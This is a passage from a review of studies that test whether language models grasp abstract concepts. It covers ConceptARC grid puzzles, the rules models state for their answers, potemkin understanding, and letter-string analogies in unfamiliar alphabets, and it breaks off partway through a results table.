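The format of the input grid may also matter. Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC, an 18-million-parameter vision network that processes the grid as a picture. It solved only 17.59% of all test inputs, but on "inside and outside" it scored 38.5%, compared with 33.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. An enclosure is easy to see in a picture, while a language model has to reconstruct it from rows of digits. The comparison is loose because VARC had also trained on the demonstrations of every task.

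Mondorf and colleagues left out proprietary models, partly to keep the results reproducible and partly out of concern about researchers' reliance on such models. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to have no published ConceptARC-100 scores. Results on related puzzles suggest they would do considerably better than 63%. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of 400 original ARC tasks, though these tasks are public and some developers have trained on them.

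ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, has a private test set. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry in that year's competition scored 91.25% on it, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Systems built on open-weight models can reach similar scores. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that uses a Qwen model and reached 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents write programs that transform the grids, test them and revise the results. Mondorf and colleagues' models had to produce each grid directly, so their scores depend on that method as well as on the models themselves.

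### Why scores fell on the new set

The eight models averaged 54.39% on the original ConceptARC and 31.18% on ConceptARC-100. This surprised Mondorf and colleagues, who had judged the new tasks easier than the old ones, or at least no harder, after their own review. They suggest that the original tasks may have been in some models' training data.

The scores by concept suggest a second cause. Qwen3.5-27B lost 59 points on "same and different" and 58 on "count", but only two on "complete shape". The original tasks for all 16 concepts have been public equally long, so a model that had seen them should have gained an advantage on most concepts. Contamination alone does not readily explain why the scores on two concepts fell so much further than the rest.

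Mondorf and colleagues point out that the counting tasks changed. The solver usually gives the count as a separate bar in the original set, but draws it as a coloured bar or stripe on top of the input grid in the new one. A model that counts correctly can fail if it does not work out where the stripe belongs. On the other 14 concepts, Qwen still lost 18 points on average, and contamination could account for some of that.

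The models rank in the same order on both sets, which is evidence against contamination that strongly favoured a few models, but not against contamination that helped all of them. A human baseline would be more useful, because if people did equally well on both sets, greater difficulty would be a less likely explanation. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new tasks to be no harder, based on inspection by people who already knew how the generator works.

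Qwen3.5-27B solved 95.6% of one sample of "same and different" tasks and 36.3% of another. Whatever the cause, this gap makes it hard to say whether the model has the concept. A score for a concept always depends on which tasks the tester chose, so anyone reporting the score should also describe the tasks.

### One input right, or all ten

The strict score is the share of tasks on which a model answers every test input correctly, which an average over test inputs does not show. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten inputs in 93.21% of tasks and all ten in 23.17%.

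Those figures are easier to interpret when compared with two simple patterns. If the model had an independent 63.48% chance of solving each input, its probability of getting all ten right would be 0.6348¹⁰, or about 1.1%. The second pattern is that the model solves either every input in a task or none of them.

| Pattern with an average of 63.48% | All ten correct | One to nine correct | None correct |
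|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 1.1% | 98.9% | under 0.01% |
| All or nothing | 63.5% | 0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.2% | 70.0% | 6.8% |

The model solves every test input in a task about twenty times as often as it would if its successes on those inputs were independent, so its successes cluster by task. This could be because it has the right rule in some tasks and lacks it in others, but successes would also cluster if some tasks were easier and the model had a fixed chance of solving each input within a task.

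Qwen3.5-27B partly solved 70% of the tasks, and on those it answered an average of 5.8 of the ten inputs correctly.

The model may have the right rule but make slips in drawing the grid, and even rare slips greatly lower a strict score. A solver that always has the right rule but gets one grid in ten wrong will solve all ten inputs in only 35% of tasks. If every full solution came from the right rule, a strict score of 23% could mean that the model found the rule in 39% of tasks and slipped on one grid in twenty, or found it in 66% of tasks and slipped on one grid in ten.

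The model may instead have a rule that is partly right. "Recolour the line nearest the middle" gives the correct grid whenever the enclosed line is also the one nearest the middle. The model may also have used different rules for different inputs. Mondorf and colleagues presented each test input separately, together with the three demonstrations, so the model had to infer the rule again each time. A person who has worked out a rule normally keeps it for the next grid, but the models could not, so "inconsistent" may be an unfair word for what they did.

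A perfect score on ten test inputs does not prove that the model used the intended rule either. A shortcut that agrees with that rule on nine inputs out of ten will pass a test of three randomly chosen inputs 73% of the time, but a test of ten only 35% of the time.

Faulty tasks could also lower the strict score. Mondorf and colleagues found that in 68.88% of tasks, each of the ten inputs was solved by at least one model. Impossible inputs therefore cannot explain most of Qwen's incomplete tasks. The other 31% of tasks each contain at least one input that no model solved, but the reviewers considered nearly all of these tasks valid, so the most likely explanation is that some inputs are hard.

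The original ConceptARC shows the same clustering on a smaller scale. With two guesses per input, the model in *BDH-CQ* solved 77.92% of the 480 inputs and 59.38% of the 160 tasks. It solved all three inputs in 95 tasks, two in 37, one in 15 and none in 13. If success on each input had been independent, the model would have solved all three inputs in about 76 tasks and none in only about two.

Similar average scores on inputs can hide differences in how many tasks a model completes. In ConceptARC, the model solved 20 of the 30 inputs for "copy" and 19 of the 30 for "move to boundary". But it solved all three inputs in only two of the ten "copy" tasks, compared with five for "move to boundary". In at least six of the other eight "copy" tasks, it must have solved two inputs and missed the third. With only ten tasks in each group, the difference could be partly chance, but a tester would still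 want to examine the wrong grids.

### More demonstrations, and better ones

Three demonstrations can be consistent with many rules. Mondorf and colleagues tested how much this ambiguity matters with VARC, the small vision network. They first trained it on the three demonstrations for each of the 1,600 tasks. VARC also learned a separate list of numbers for each task to represent the rule. It then attempted each task's ten test inputs, solving 17.59% of the inputs and completing 2% of the tasks.

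After being retrained with 24 demonstrations per task, VARC solved 77.4% of the same inputs and completed 58.3% of the tasks, beating all eight reasoning models on both measures. The extra demonstrations presumably ruled out partial rules that had fitted the first three. The result also supports the reviewers' view that most of the tasks are sound, because a network could hardly complete so many if their rules were inconsistent.

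These results do not show that VARC has the 16 concepts and the larger models lack them. VARC trained on demonstrations of every task on which it was later tested, and its test inputs changed only the grids. This variant test does not show whether the network would solve a new "inside" task with a different rule. The reasoning models received no training on these tasks and saw three demonstrations, compared with 24 for VARC. Mondorf and colleagues did not test those models with more demonstrations.

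A single well-chosen demonstration can also improve a model's score. Engdahl and colleagues made new tasks in which the solver recolours only the cells inside all of several nested frames. The demonstrations had at most three or four frames, and the test inputs had five. Their model solved 19 of the 24 test inputs, and all 24 after they added a demonstration with five frames.

They did the same with tasks that require sorting bars by height. The model solved none of 24 eight-bar inputs when the demonstrations showed only shorter sequences, and 13 when one demonstration had eight bars.

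The wrong answers in the two families also differed, although exact marking scores them all as zero. In a larger run with five nested frames, every output had the correct size, more than 99.9% of the cells were right, and a typical error involved a single decision about what was inside what. This suggests that the model had most of what it needed but failed at an unfamiliar depth. With eight bars, only three of 24 outputs had the correct dimensions, which suggests that the model could not produce an answer of that length, whatever it had inferred about order.

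### What the models represent internally

If a model has a concept that it uses in many tasks, one might expect its internal state to be similar whenever the concept is involved. Mondorf and colleagues looked for this similarity in Qwen3.5-27B. They gave the model the three demonstrations of a task and recorded its state, a long list of numbers, at the end of the last one. They repeated this with eight different sets of demonstrations for the same task and averaged the results to get one vector h for each task at each layer.

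They then asked how often two tasks with the same label have more similar vectors than two tasks with different labels. Let tasks i and j share a label and let task k have another one. The measure is

P( d(hᵢ, hⱼ) < d(hᵢ, hₖ) ),

where d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. A label that has nothing to do with the vectors gives 50%, and a label that separates them perfectly gives 100%.

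In the first layers, the vectors grouped mainly by layout. Grouping by action strengthened in later layers and peaked at 73.4%. In that layer, grouping by concept reached 64.5%, by layout 62.5% and by selector 57.7%. Two tasks that both move objects tend to have similar vectors, even if one is about "inside" and the other about "above".

Because tasks with the same action might simply look alike, Mondorf and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tasks j and k that shared a layout and had similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. The figure for action dropped by less than two points, to 71.6%. When they replaced the model's vectors with a list of visible features of the grids, the figure was about 60%, so appearance explains some of the grouping but not most of it.

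The figure for concepts is harder to interpret because half of the concepts are operations, so grouping by concept partly repeats grouping by action. For a relation such as "inside", the concept lies mostly in the selector, and grouping by selector was the weakest of the four groupings. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model's state reflects the action much better than the objects it applies to.

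That reading is uncertain for two reasons. Cosine distance mostly reflects the largest components of the vector, so a small component that records containment could be usable by the model and still hardly affect the distance. The researchers also recorded the state before the model had seen a test input or written any reasoning, and a reasoning model may work out which objects matter only while it reasons.

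VARC's learned records of the rules group more strongly by action (86.2%) than by concept (70.8%). One cluster contains tasks from several concepts that all make objects grow outward. Within it, tasks that enlarge objects inside a region lie apart from those that enlarge objects outside one, which shows that a relation can be present at a finer grain than the clusters.

All of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the grouping to solve tasks. Lovering and Pavlick's image networks kept making distinctions even after the researchers deleted the component that seemed to support them. For future work, Mondorf and colleagues propose a similar intervention, pushing the state for one task towards another cluster and checking whether the model then performs the other action. The grouping is not sufficient for solving tasks, because Mondorf and colleagues measured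 it across all 1,600 tasks and Qwen3.5-27B completes fewer than a quarter of them.

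## Stating a concept and applying it

A correct grid doesn't reveal the rule behind it, and a model's internal state is hard to interpret, so researchers can also ask the model to state its rule and compare that rule with its answer. Beger and colleagues did this with the 480 test inputs of ConceptARC, a collection of grid tasks grouped by concept. They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for an output grid and a rule in plain words, then sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. An intended rule uses the abstraction the task's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits the demonstrations through some other pattern, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them.

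In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the ones in between. The models received the grids as digits, and each stated a different kind of rule:

- Claude's rule was intended: remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions.
- Gemini's rule was unintended: sort the shapes by size, use the colour's number to break ties, and remove the first two.
- o3's rule was incorrect: remove every shape of the smallest size. This does not account for all of the demonstrations.

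Gemini's rule gave the wrong grid for the test input, but unintended rules can also give the right answer. In another task, the output is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude found the colours that occurred least often and chose the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to be right.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is supposed to measure. A student can perform well without the competence by copying an answer, or perform badly despite having it by misreading the question. Beger and colleagues used the stated rules as extra evidence about competence.

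When the tasks were presented as text, o3 at medium reasoning effort scored slightly higher than people (77.1% against 73.0%). When o3 could also write and run programs, it scored 75.6%, and about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people.

The table covers runs in which the models could use programs. The fourth column is the share of all test inputs, including those with wrong grids, for which the solver stated the intended rule. On text, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right. It stated the intended rule for 72.7% of those and 9.4% of the wrong ones, so its share is 0.756 × 0.727 + 0.244 × 0.094, or about 57%.

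| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Intended rules, all test inputs | Unintended or incorrect rules, correct grids only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 18.6% |
| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 39.4% |
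| People | Images | 73.0% | at least 54.0% | 7.3% |

The human figure in the fourth column is a minimum because the researchers who ran the human study collected rules only for correct grids.

On text, Claude produced the fewest correct grids of the three models, far fewer than o3, but it tied with o3 for stating the intended rule most often. For about 13% of the test inputs, Claude stated the intended rule but returned a wrong grid. Some of those errors were only in the format of the answer, and accepting other formats would have raised Claude's score from 55.0% to 59.2%.

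With images, every model stated the intended rule more often than it produced the correct grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already reported that GPT-4V did substantially worse on ConceptARC images than GPT-4 did on text. The stated rules help explain such drops. The newer models often misjudged the grid's size, misplaced objects slightly or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

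Programs helped o3 mainly by letting it use computer-vision software to read the images. Without programs, o3 produced correct grids for 5.6% of the images but stated the intended rule for about 30%. With programs, those rates rose by 24 and 10 percentage points, respectively. Accuracy therefore overstated o3's grasp of the intended abstractions on text and understated it on images.

The size of the required answer also affects performance. On text, o3 did better than people on "count" (80% against 61%), where the output is often a single row or column. On "clean up", where the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of the grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. The need to copy a large grid cannot fully explain this low score, because 52% of the models' "clean up" rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across all the concepts.

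### Does the stated rule explain the answer?

A stated rule may not reflect the concept a solver used. The solver might have the right concept and describe it badly, or produce a grid by one method and then make up a rule to match it. Beger and colleagues found that, for every model, over 90% of the rules described the grids that came with them. This makes the rules useful evidence, but a rule made up afterward could match its grid just as well.

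The sorting also required judgement. Four annotators independently classified 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on 85% of the rules on average. With three or four possible labels, some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement.

The models were less consistent than the annotators. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test inputs three times. The overall rates barely changed, but a model gave the same kind of rule in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of these inputs. A single unintended rule therefore does not show that the model cannot find the intended one. Across all the text runs, at least one of the three models stated the intended rule for 454 of the 480 test inputs, though no single model did so reliably.

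### Valid but unintended rules

Beger and colleagues do not call unintended rules wrong, and more than one rule can fit the grids. In some cases, even the label "unintended" is debatable. For a task about "inside and outside", Gemini proposed erasing a magenta cell if it touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The annotators called this rule unintended because it relies on connections between neighbouring cells. But the area connected to the edge is the area outside a closed outline, so the rule is close to a definition of "outside". It would fail for a magenta cell in the middle of a large magenta object, because that cell touches no black cell.

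Other rules have a weaker connection to the concept. In one task, the goal is to identify the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle around all its cells. This rule works when the shapes on top hide much of the one below. It would have solved the task's other test inputs too, but it would fail if the top shape were a thin outline and the bottom one a nearly complete square.

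A tester could settle many of these disputes with a foil for each unintended rule. Beger and colleagues mostly judged the wording of the rules, so their 27% does not estimate how often o3 would fail on such foils.

### Pictures, numbers and missing rules

The human comparison is also weak because people saw coloured pictures, while o3 received digits. The pictures contained no colour numbers, so people could not sort by them. This difference may also partly explain why people wrote more often about objects, shapes and lines in their rules, while models wrote more often about cells, rows and values. No one has tested how people would describe the tasks if they also received digits.

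Beger and colleagues reply that they were questioning commentators' use of high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that what people would do with digits doesn't matter for that inference. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that people and models would differ if both had the same input.

A small experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, suggests that the digits do matter. The researchers replaced each digit in the puzzles with a symbol (0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark). The model's accuracy, averaged over two runs, fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on public ARC tasks and from 23.0% to 15.1% on ARC-AGI-2. This is a variant test, because only the notation changed. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on digit-coded puzzles and possibly to numerical shortcuts. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read.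 The researchers could have checked this by asking the model to copy rows of the same symbols.

The gap between o3 and people also depends on how unclassified rules are counted. The annotators could not classify about 19% of the human rules for correct grids because the participant wrote nothing useful or the rule was unclear. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26% instead of 7%, almost the same as o3's. If they were like the classified rules, it would be 9%. The second assumption is more plausible, since people often write vague instructions for things they understand, but the data do not rule out a much smaller gap.

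The three models are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have sorted their successors' ConceptARC rules in this way. The 27% and 19% figures are therefore not estimates for current models.

### Keystones and potemkins

Knowing the rule for one puzzle is only a small part of having a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked models to define general concepts, such as the haiku, and then use them. They began with an argument about why exams work for people.

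Let X be the set of all strings that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each string it treats as valid and 0 to every other string. The correct interpretation is f\*. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that, for every f in H,

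if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets every keystone right must therefore have the correct interpretation. A few questions can be enough because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. But a model may have an interpretation that is not in H. If that interpretation agrees with f\* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere, the model has potemkin understanding. Each string on which they differ is called a potemkin, after the façades known as Potemkin villages.

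Suppose people interpreted "haiku" in only three ways. The correct interpretation requires lines of five, seven and five syllables, a mistaken one has eight syllables in the middle line, and a loose one accepts any three-line poem. A model has a fourth interpretation, which accepts any three-line poem with 17 syllables in total.

| Interpretation | Accepts 5-7-5 | Accepts 5-8-5 | Accepts 6-6-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
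| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Mistaken | No | Yes | No |
| Loose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model's | Yes | No | Yes |

For people, the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only someone with the correct interpretation rejects it. The model also rejects it, because it has 18 syllables, but accepts the 6-6-5 poem, which has 17. The model is using a shortcut, counting the total syllables instead of those in each line. The keystone doesn't expose this shortcut because the exam's author was thinking of human mistakes.

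Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. That condition is stronger than necessary, because a keystone set S works for models whenever no wrong interpretation a model might have agrees with f\* on all of S. Both conditions are hard to check because nobody can list every interpretation a model or a person might have. Some people probably remember only that a haiku has 17 syllables, and if so, the 5-8-5 poem isn't a keystone for people either.

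### Seven models and 32 concepts

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to define each concept and then use it in three ways:

- classify examples as true or false instances of the concept;
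- generate an example that meets extra conditions;
- edit an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance.

Asking a model to explain a concept and then apply it is close to a concept-level test, because the task changes while the concept stays the same. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem. But when it had to complete a line to rhyme with "out", it chose "soft". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. In another case, it stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2 (any length between 5 and 9).

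The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). On concepts that a model had defined correctly, the average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses between yes and no is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to give guessing a rate of 1. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The other two rates are plain error rates, so the models made the fewest errors when classifying, although the published numbers seem to show the opposite. In another version of the paper, the overall classification rate is given as 0.44, but the rates for the seven models in the same table average 0.55.

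The results vary a great deal by subject. The next table undoes the doubling and averages the seven models' error rates.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at classifying examples from game theory and worst at generating them. The extra conditions on the generated examples probably account for much of this. For one concept, a model had to invent a game in which a particular player chooses the first action with a given probability in equilibrium. That takes arithmetic and some trial and error, and a person who understands equilibrium could also get it wrong. Each model generated only one game-theory example per concept, so its score for generating them is based on at most nine answers.

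The difficulty with psychological biases may come from the labels. The examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a given bias, and the majority judgment became the label. A model whose answer differs from the label may have misunderstood the bias or read an ambiguous post differently. The same models rarely failed when they had to write an example of a bias.

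### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on these questions. They argue from selected examples that a person who understands the concepts would not make such mistakes. The ABAB case is convincing, but hand-picked cases cannot provide a human error rate, and without one nobody can tell how much of the 27% or the 40% is specific to models.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues this point. Its author notes that students memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them, so a definition is a poor keystone even for people. The author also complains that the doubling makes the failures look larger. This is fair for classification, but the post halves the generating and editing rates too, giving 20% for each instead of the correct 40%. The author still treats the results as some evidence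 that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would fail less often than 20% to 30% of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the worry about definitions. In a simulation, they counted a concept as understood if a model went on to answer ten classification questions correctly. This happened 19% of the time when the keystone was a definition alone, and 40% of the time when the model also had to answer four classification questions correctly first. They call this gain modest, but the standard is severe. A model that was right 91% of the time on each question, independently, would answer all ten correctly in only 39% of attempts. The gain therefore suggests that a few classification questions are a much better keystone than a definition.

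*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) provides some evidence about human consistency from a different kind of question. People and language models completed short descriptions of everyday causes and effects, in which changing one word could reverse the right answer. In a description of soup, both did well when the soup should get warmer but badly when it was on the table and should get colder. Human errors were less orderly than the keystone argument requires, since success on one question did not guarantee success on a very similar one. The study did not test definitions, so it gives no human baseline for the 32 concepts.

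### Models that contradict themselves

A model could fail to use a concept because it has a wrong but consistent idea of it, or because its answers follow no single idea. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to generate true and false examples of the 32 concepts, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own example was an instance of the concept. This test needs no answer key because it only checks whether a model's answers match each other, and the answers of a model with a consistent mistake would still match.

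After removing the doubling again, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32% and Claude 3.5 in about 30%, while two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 2%. Writing out intermediate steps may therefore remove most of this inconsistency. But DeepSeek-R1, though consistent, still failed 52% of the editing questions.

Mancoridis and colleagues also built a fully automatic test. After answering a question from a general-knowledge benchmark, a model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded answers to them. Some were its own answers, and others contained an error it had planted on purpose. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time overall, and 33% of the time for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues double the overall rate to 0.62 and call it a lower bound on potemkins, because the test misses any mistake that a model makes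 both when answering and when grading. But some wrong grades could come from simple slips, or from planted errors that were not really errors, so 0.62 is a lower bound only if every contradiction counts as a misunderstanding.

### Newer models

Later studies have found similar gaps in newer models. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models had to judge whether definitions of technical terms were correct. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning, misjudged sound definitions for at least a quarter of the terms. Models were better at rejecting falsified definitions, and when they rejected a sound one they tended to invent a fault in it. A model that is too ready to find fault would produce this pattern even if it knew the terms. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on definitions as the test of understanding,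 since the score depends on whether the model has to write the definition or judge it.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) concerns theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and believe. On a set of stories called SimpleToM, models were 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points more accurate on direct questions about a character's state of mind than on questions about predicting or judging the character's behaviour. Extra help in the prompt and further training each closed part of the gap. If help in the prompt is enough to raise accuracy, the model probably already had the ability but did not use it. Improvement through training is harder to interpret, because training can also teach the model an ability it lacked.

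*PotARCin* applies the potemkin design to grid puzzles. Beger and colleagues took 400 public ARC tasks and asked models to use each task's rule in five ways: write a program for it, judge whether five pairs of grids obey it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar scores on the ordinary puzzles, but Gemini succeeded at all five uses on 58% of the tasks and Claude on 38%. GPT-5.4 succeeded at all five on 47%. On 50 new handmade tasks, no model succeeded at all five on more than 8%.

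A solver is less likely to pass five tests than one, regardless of what it understands. A model with an independent 87% chance on each use would pass all five only about half the time. To allow for this, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. Trying each of the five uses once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single use five times exposed one in 20.2%. Since repetition alone produced most of the failures, much of the low score seems to be ordinary unreliability.

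Writing the program was among the hardest uses, and on the new tasks it was the hardest for every model. This reverses the pattern in Mancoridis and colleagues' study, where the models nearly always gave correct definitions. Their training data probably included many definitions of "haiku" and "sunk cost fallacy", whereas they had to work out the rule of a new puzzle. The comparison between uses is uneven, because Beger and colleagues checked each program on hundreds of grids and each reconstructed input only once.

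Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model wrote a program that solved the task's own examples but then gave a wrong answer in another use of the rule. On the public tasks, only 21% of those wrong answers agreed with the model's program. In these cases, the model may have been following a rule that fits the demonstrations but differs from the official one. The other 79% contradicted the rule the model itself had written, and the researchers regard this as a failure similar to a potemkin.

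Each use took place in a new conversation, however, so the model never saw its program during the other uses. It had to infer the rule again from the demonstrations, and may have inferred a different one. Giving the model its own program and asking it to judge the same pairs of grids would help show whether it failed to apply a rule it knew or failed to find the same rule twice. People would need to take the same test under both conditions. Two or three members of the research team tried the ordinary puzzle for each of the 50 new tasks, and one correct answer was enough to keep the task, so there is no human score for the five uses.

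## Letter-string analogies in unfamiliar alphabets

Sorting models' stated rules by hand is slow, and a model may make up its rule after answering. Another way to test for a concept is to keep a puzzle's rule but replace the familiar material it applies to. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with letter strings, and the results led to a long dispute about what such a test can show.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies in the 1980s. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they see the rule as "replace the last letter with its successor", the next letter in the alphabet. The answer i j k e is also defensible, since it follows the rule "replace the last letter with e". No answer is strictly correct, so researchers count as correct the one they think shows the more abstract rule. Any ordered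 list has successors, so someone with the concept of a successor should be able to solve the puzzle in an alphabet they have never seen.

### The original claim

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a large set of these puzzles from six transformations.

| Transformation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e |
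| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a redundant letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

In the easiest puzzles, the second string differs from the first only in its letters. Harder puzzles add one to three "generalisations", which make the second string less like the first. After a b c d → a b c e, the solver might have to change one of these:

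- numbers instead of letters: 1 2 3 4 (answer: 1 2 3 5);
- letters in groups: i i j j k k l l (i i j j k k m m);
- a longer string: i j k l m n o p (i j k l m n o q);
- distracting letters in between: i x j x k x l x (i x j x k x m x);
- a larger interval between letters: i k m o (i k m q);
- reversed order: l k j i, where one could argue for either m k j i or l k j h.

Webb and colleagues gave the puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, so on puzzles that half the students solved, it would solve about 64%. Each added generalisation roughly halved GPT-3's odds and cut the students' odds by a third. The same types of puzzle tended to be hard for both. GPT-3 even did well on puzzles that required carrying a rule over from letters to words, as in "a b c → a b d, cold cool warm → ?".

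GPT-3 also beat students on digit matrices, a text version of Raven's puzzles, but students were better at recognising analogies between stories. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning that it arose without specific training. The advantage on letter strings may have been particular to GPT-3. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the experiments with the open model Mixtral-8x7B and found similar results for matrices and stories, but the model did not beat people on letter strings.

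### A scrambled alphabet

In *Response*, a commentary first posted in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) objected that letter-string puzzles appear on many web pages, so GPT-3's training data may have included them. They made the puzzles less familiar by shuffling all 26 letters into a new alphabet, which contains the sequence k w b f z t and, later, q a h v g m.

They also increased the interval from one letter to two. Suppose q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. The first three letters stay the same. In the new alphabet, v is followed by g and then m, so the last letter moves two places forward. The letters after f are z and t, so the answer is k w b t.

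Wrong answers to this puzzle can show what mistake the solver made. A solver who writes k w b m has copied the letter m literally, and one who writes k w b h has moved two places in the ordinary alphabet. A solver who writes k w b z has used the right alphabet but moved the wrong number of places.

GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of these puzzles for four of the six transformations. It did about as well as before on removing a redundant letter and on sorting, both of which need only letters already in the string.

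Webb had expected people to find the new puzzles much harder too, but the 121 students Hodel and West tested remained highly accurate. In a later experiment by Webb and colleagues with the same alphabet, 97 people recruited online did less well, averaging 51.5% at the larger interval. Part of the difference may be that Hodel and West showed their students an extra worked example in the scrambled alphabet, while the only example Webb and colleagues gave did not use it.

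### Counterfactual tasks and comprehension checks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, had meanwhile named this kind of test a counterfactual task and defined it in general terms. They describe a task as a function that maps an input to an output under certain background conditions. The default conditions are the ones most text assumes, such as counting in base ten. A counterfactual task keeps the reasoning procedure and changes the conditions. In base nine, for instance, 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about equally well in both bases, provided the two versions are equally hard.

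A model might fail a counterfactual task simply because it has ignored or misunderstood the new conditions. To detect this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a second and much simpler task g whose answer depends on the conditions:

g(x) under the new conditions ≠ g(x) under the default conditions.

The check for base nine was to give the next whole number. The number after 18 is 20 in base nine and 19 in base ten, so the answer shows which base the model is using. If the model passes this check but fails the task, it is less likely to have failed because it misunderstood the instructions.

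Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and drawing. The models usually did better than guessing under the new conditions, but consistently worse than under the default ones. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten. This suggests that familiarity mattered. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They acknowledge that they could not always match difficulty (base 11 has an extra digit, for example) and that designing a check relies on intuition.

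Hodel and West's own check of whether GPT-3 could process the scrambled alphabet was weak. They gave it puzzles in that alphabet with the interval still at one letter, and counted accuracy of at least 30% of the original level as a pass. GPT-3 fell short of even that on predecessor puzzles. The puzzles in the check were also full analogies, so it did not separate understanding the alphabet from solving the puzzle.

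### From two moved letters to an alphabet of symbols

In their fullest study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell varied how much the alphabet differed from the ordinary one. They rearranged 2, 5, 10 or 20 of its letters, making seven alphabets for each number, and also made alphabets of 10 or 15 symbols that are not letters. They gave the puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to 263 people recruited online, who attempted 14 each.

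The table gives average accuracy over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one. The rows for two and three generalisations include no symbol alphabets.

| Added generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
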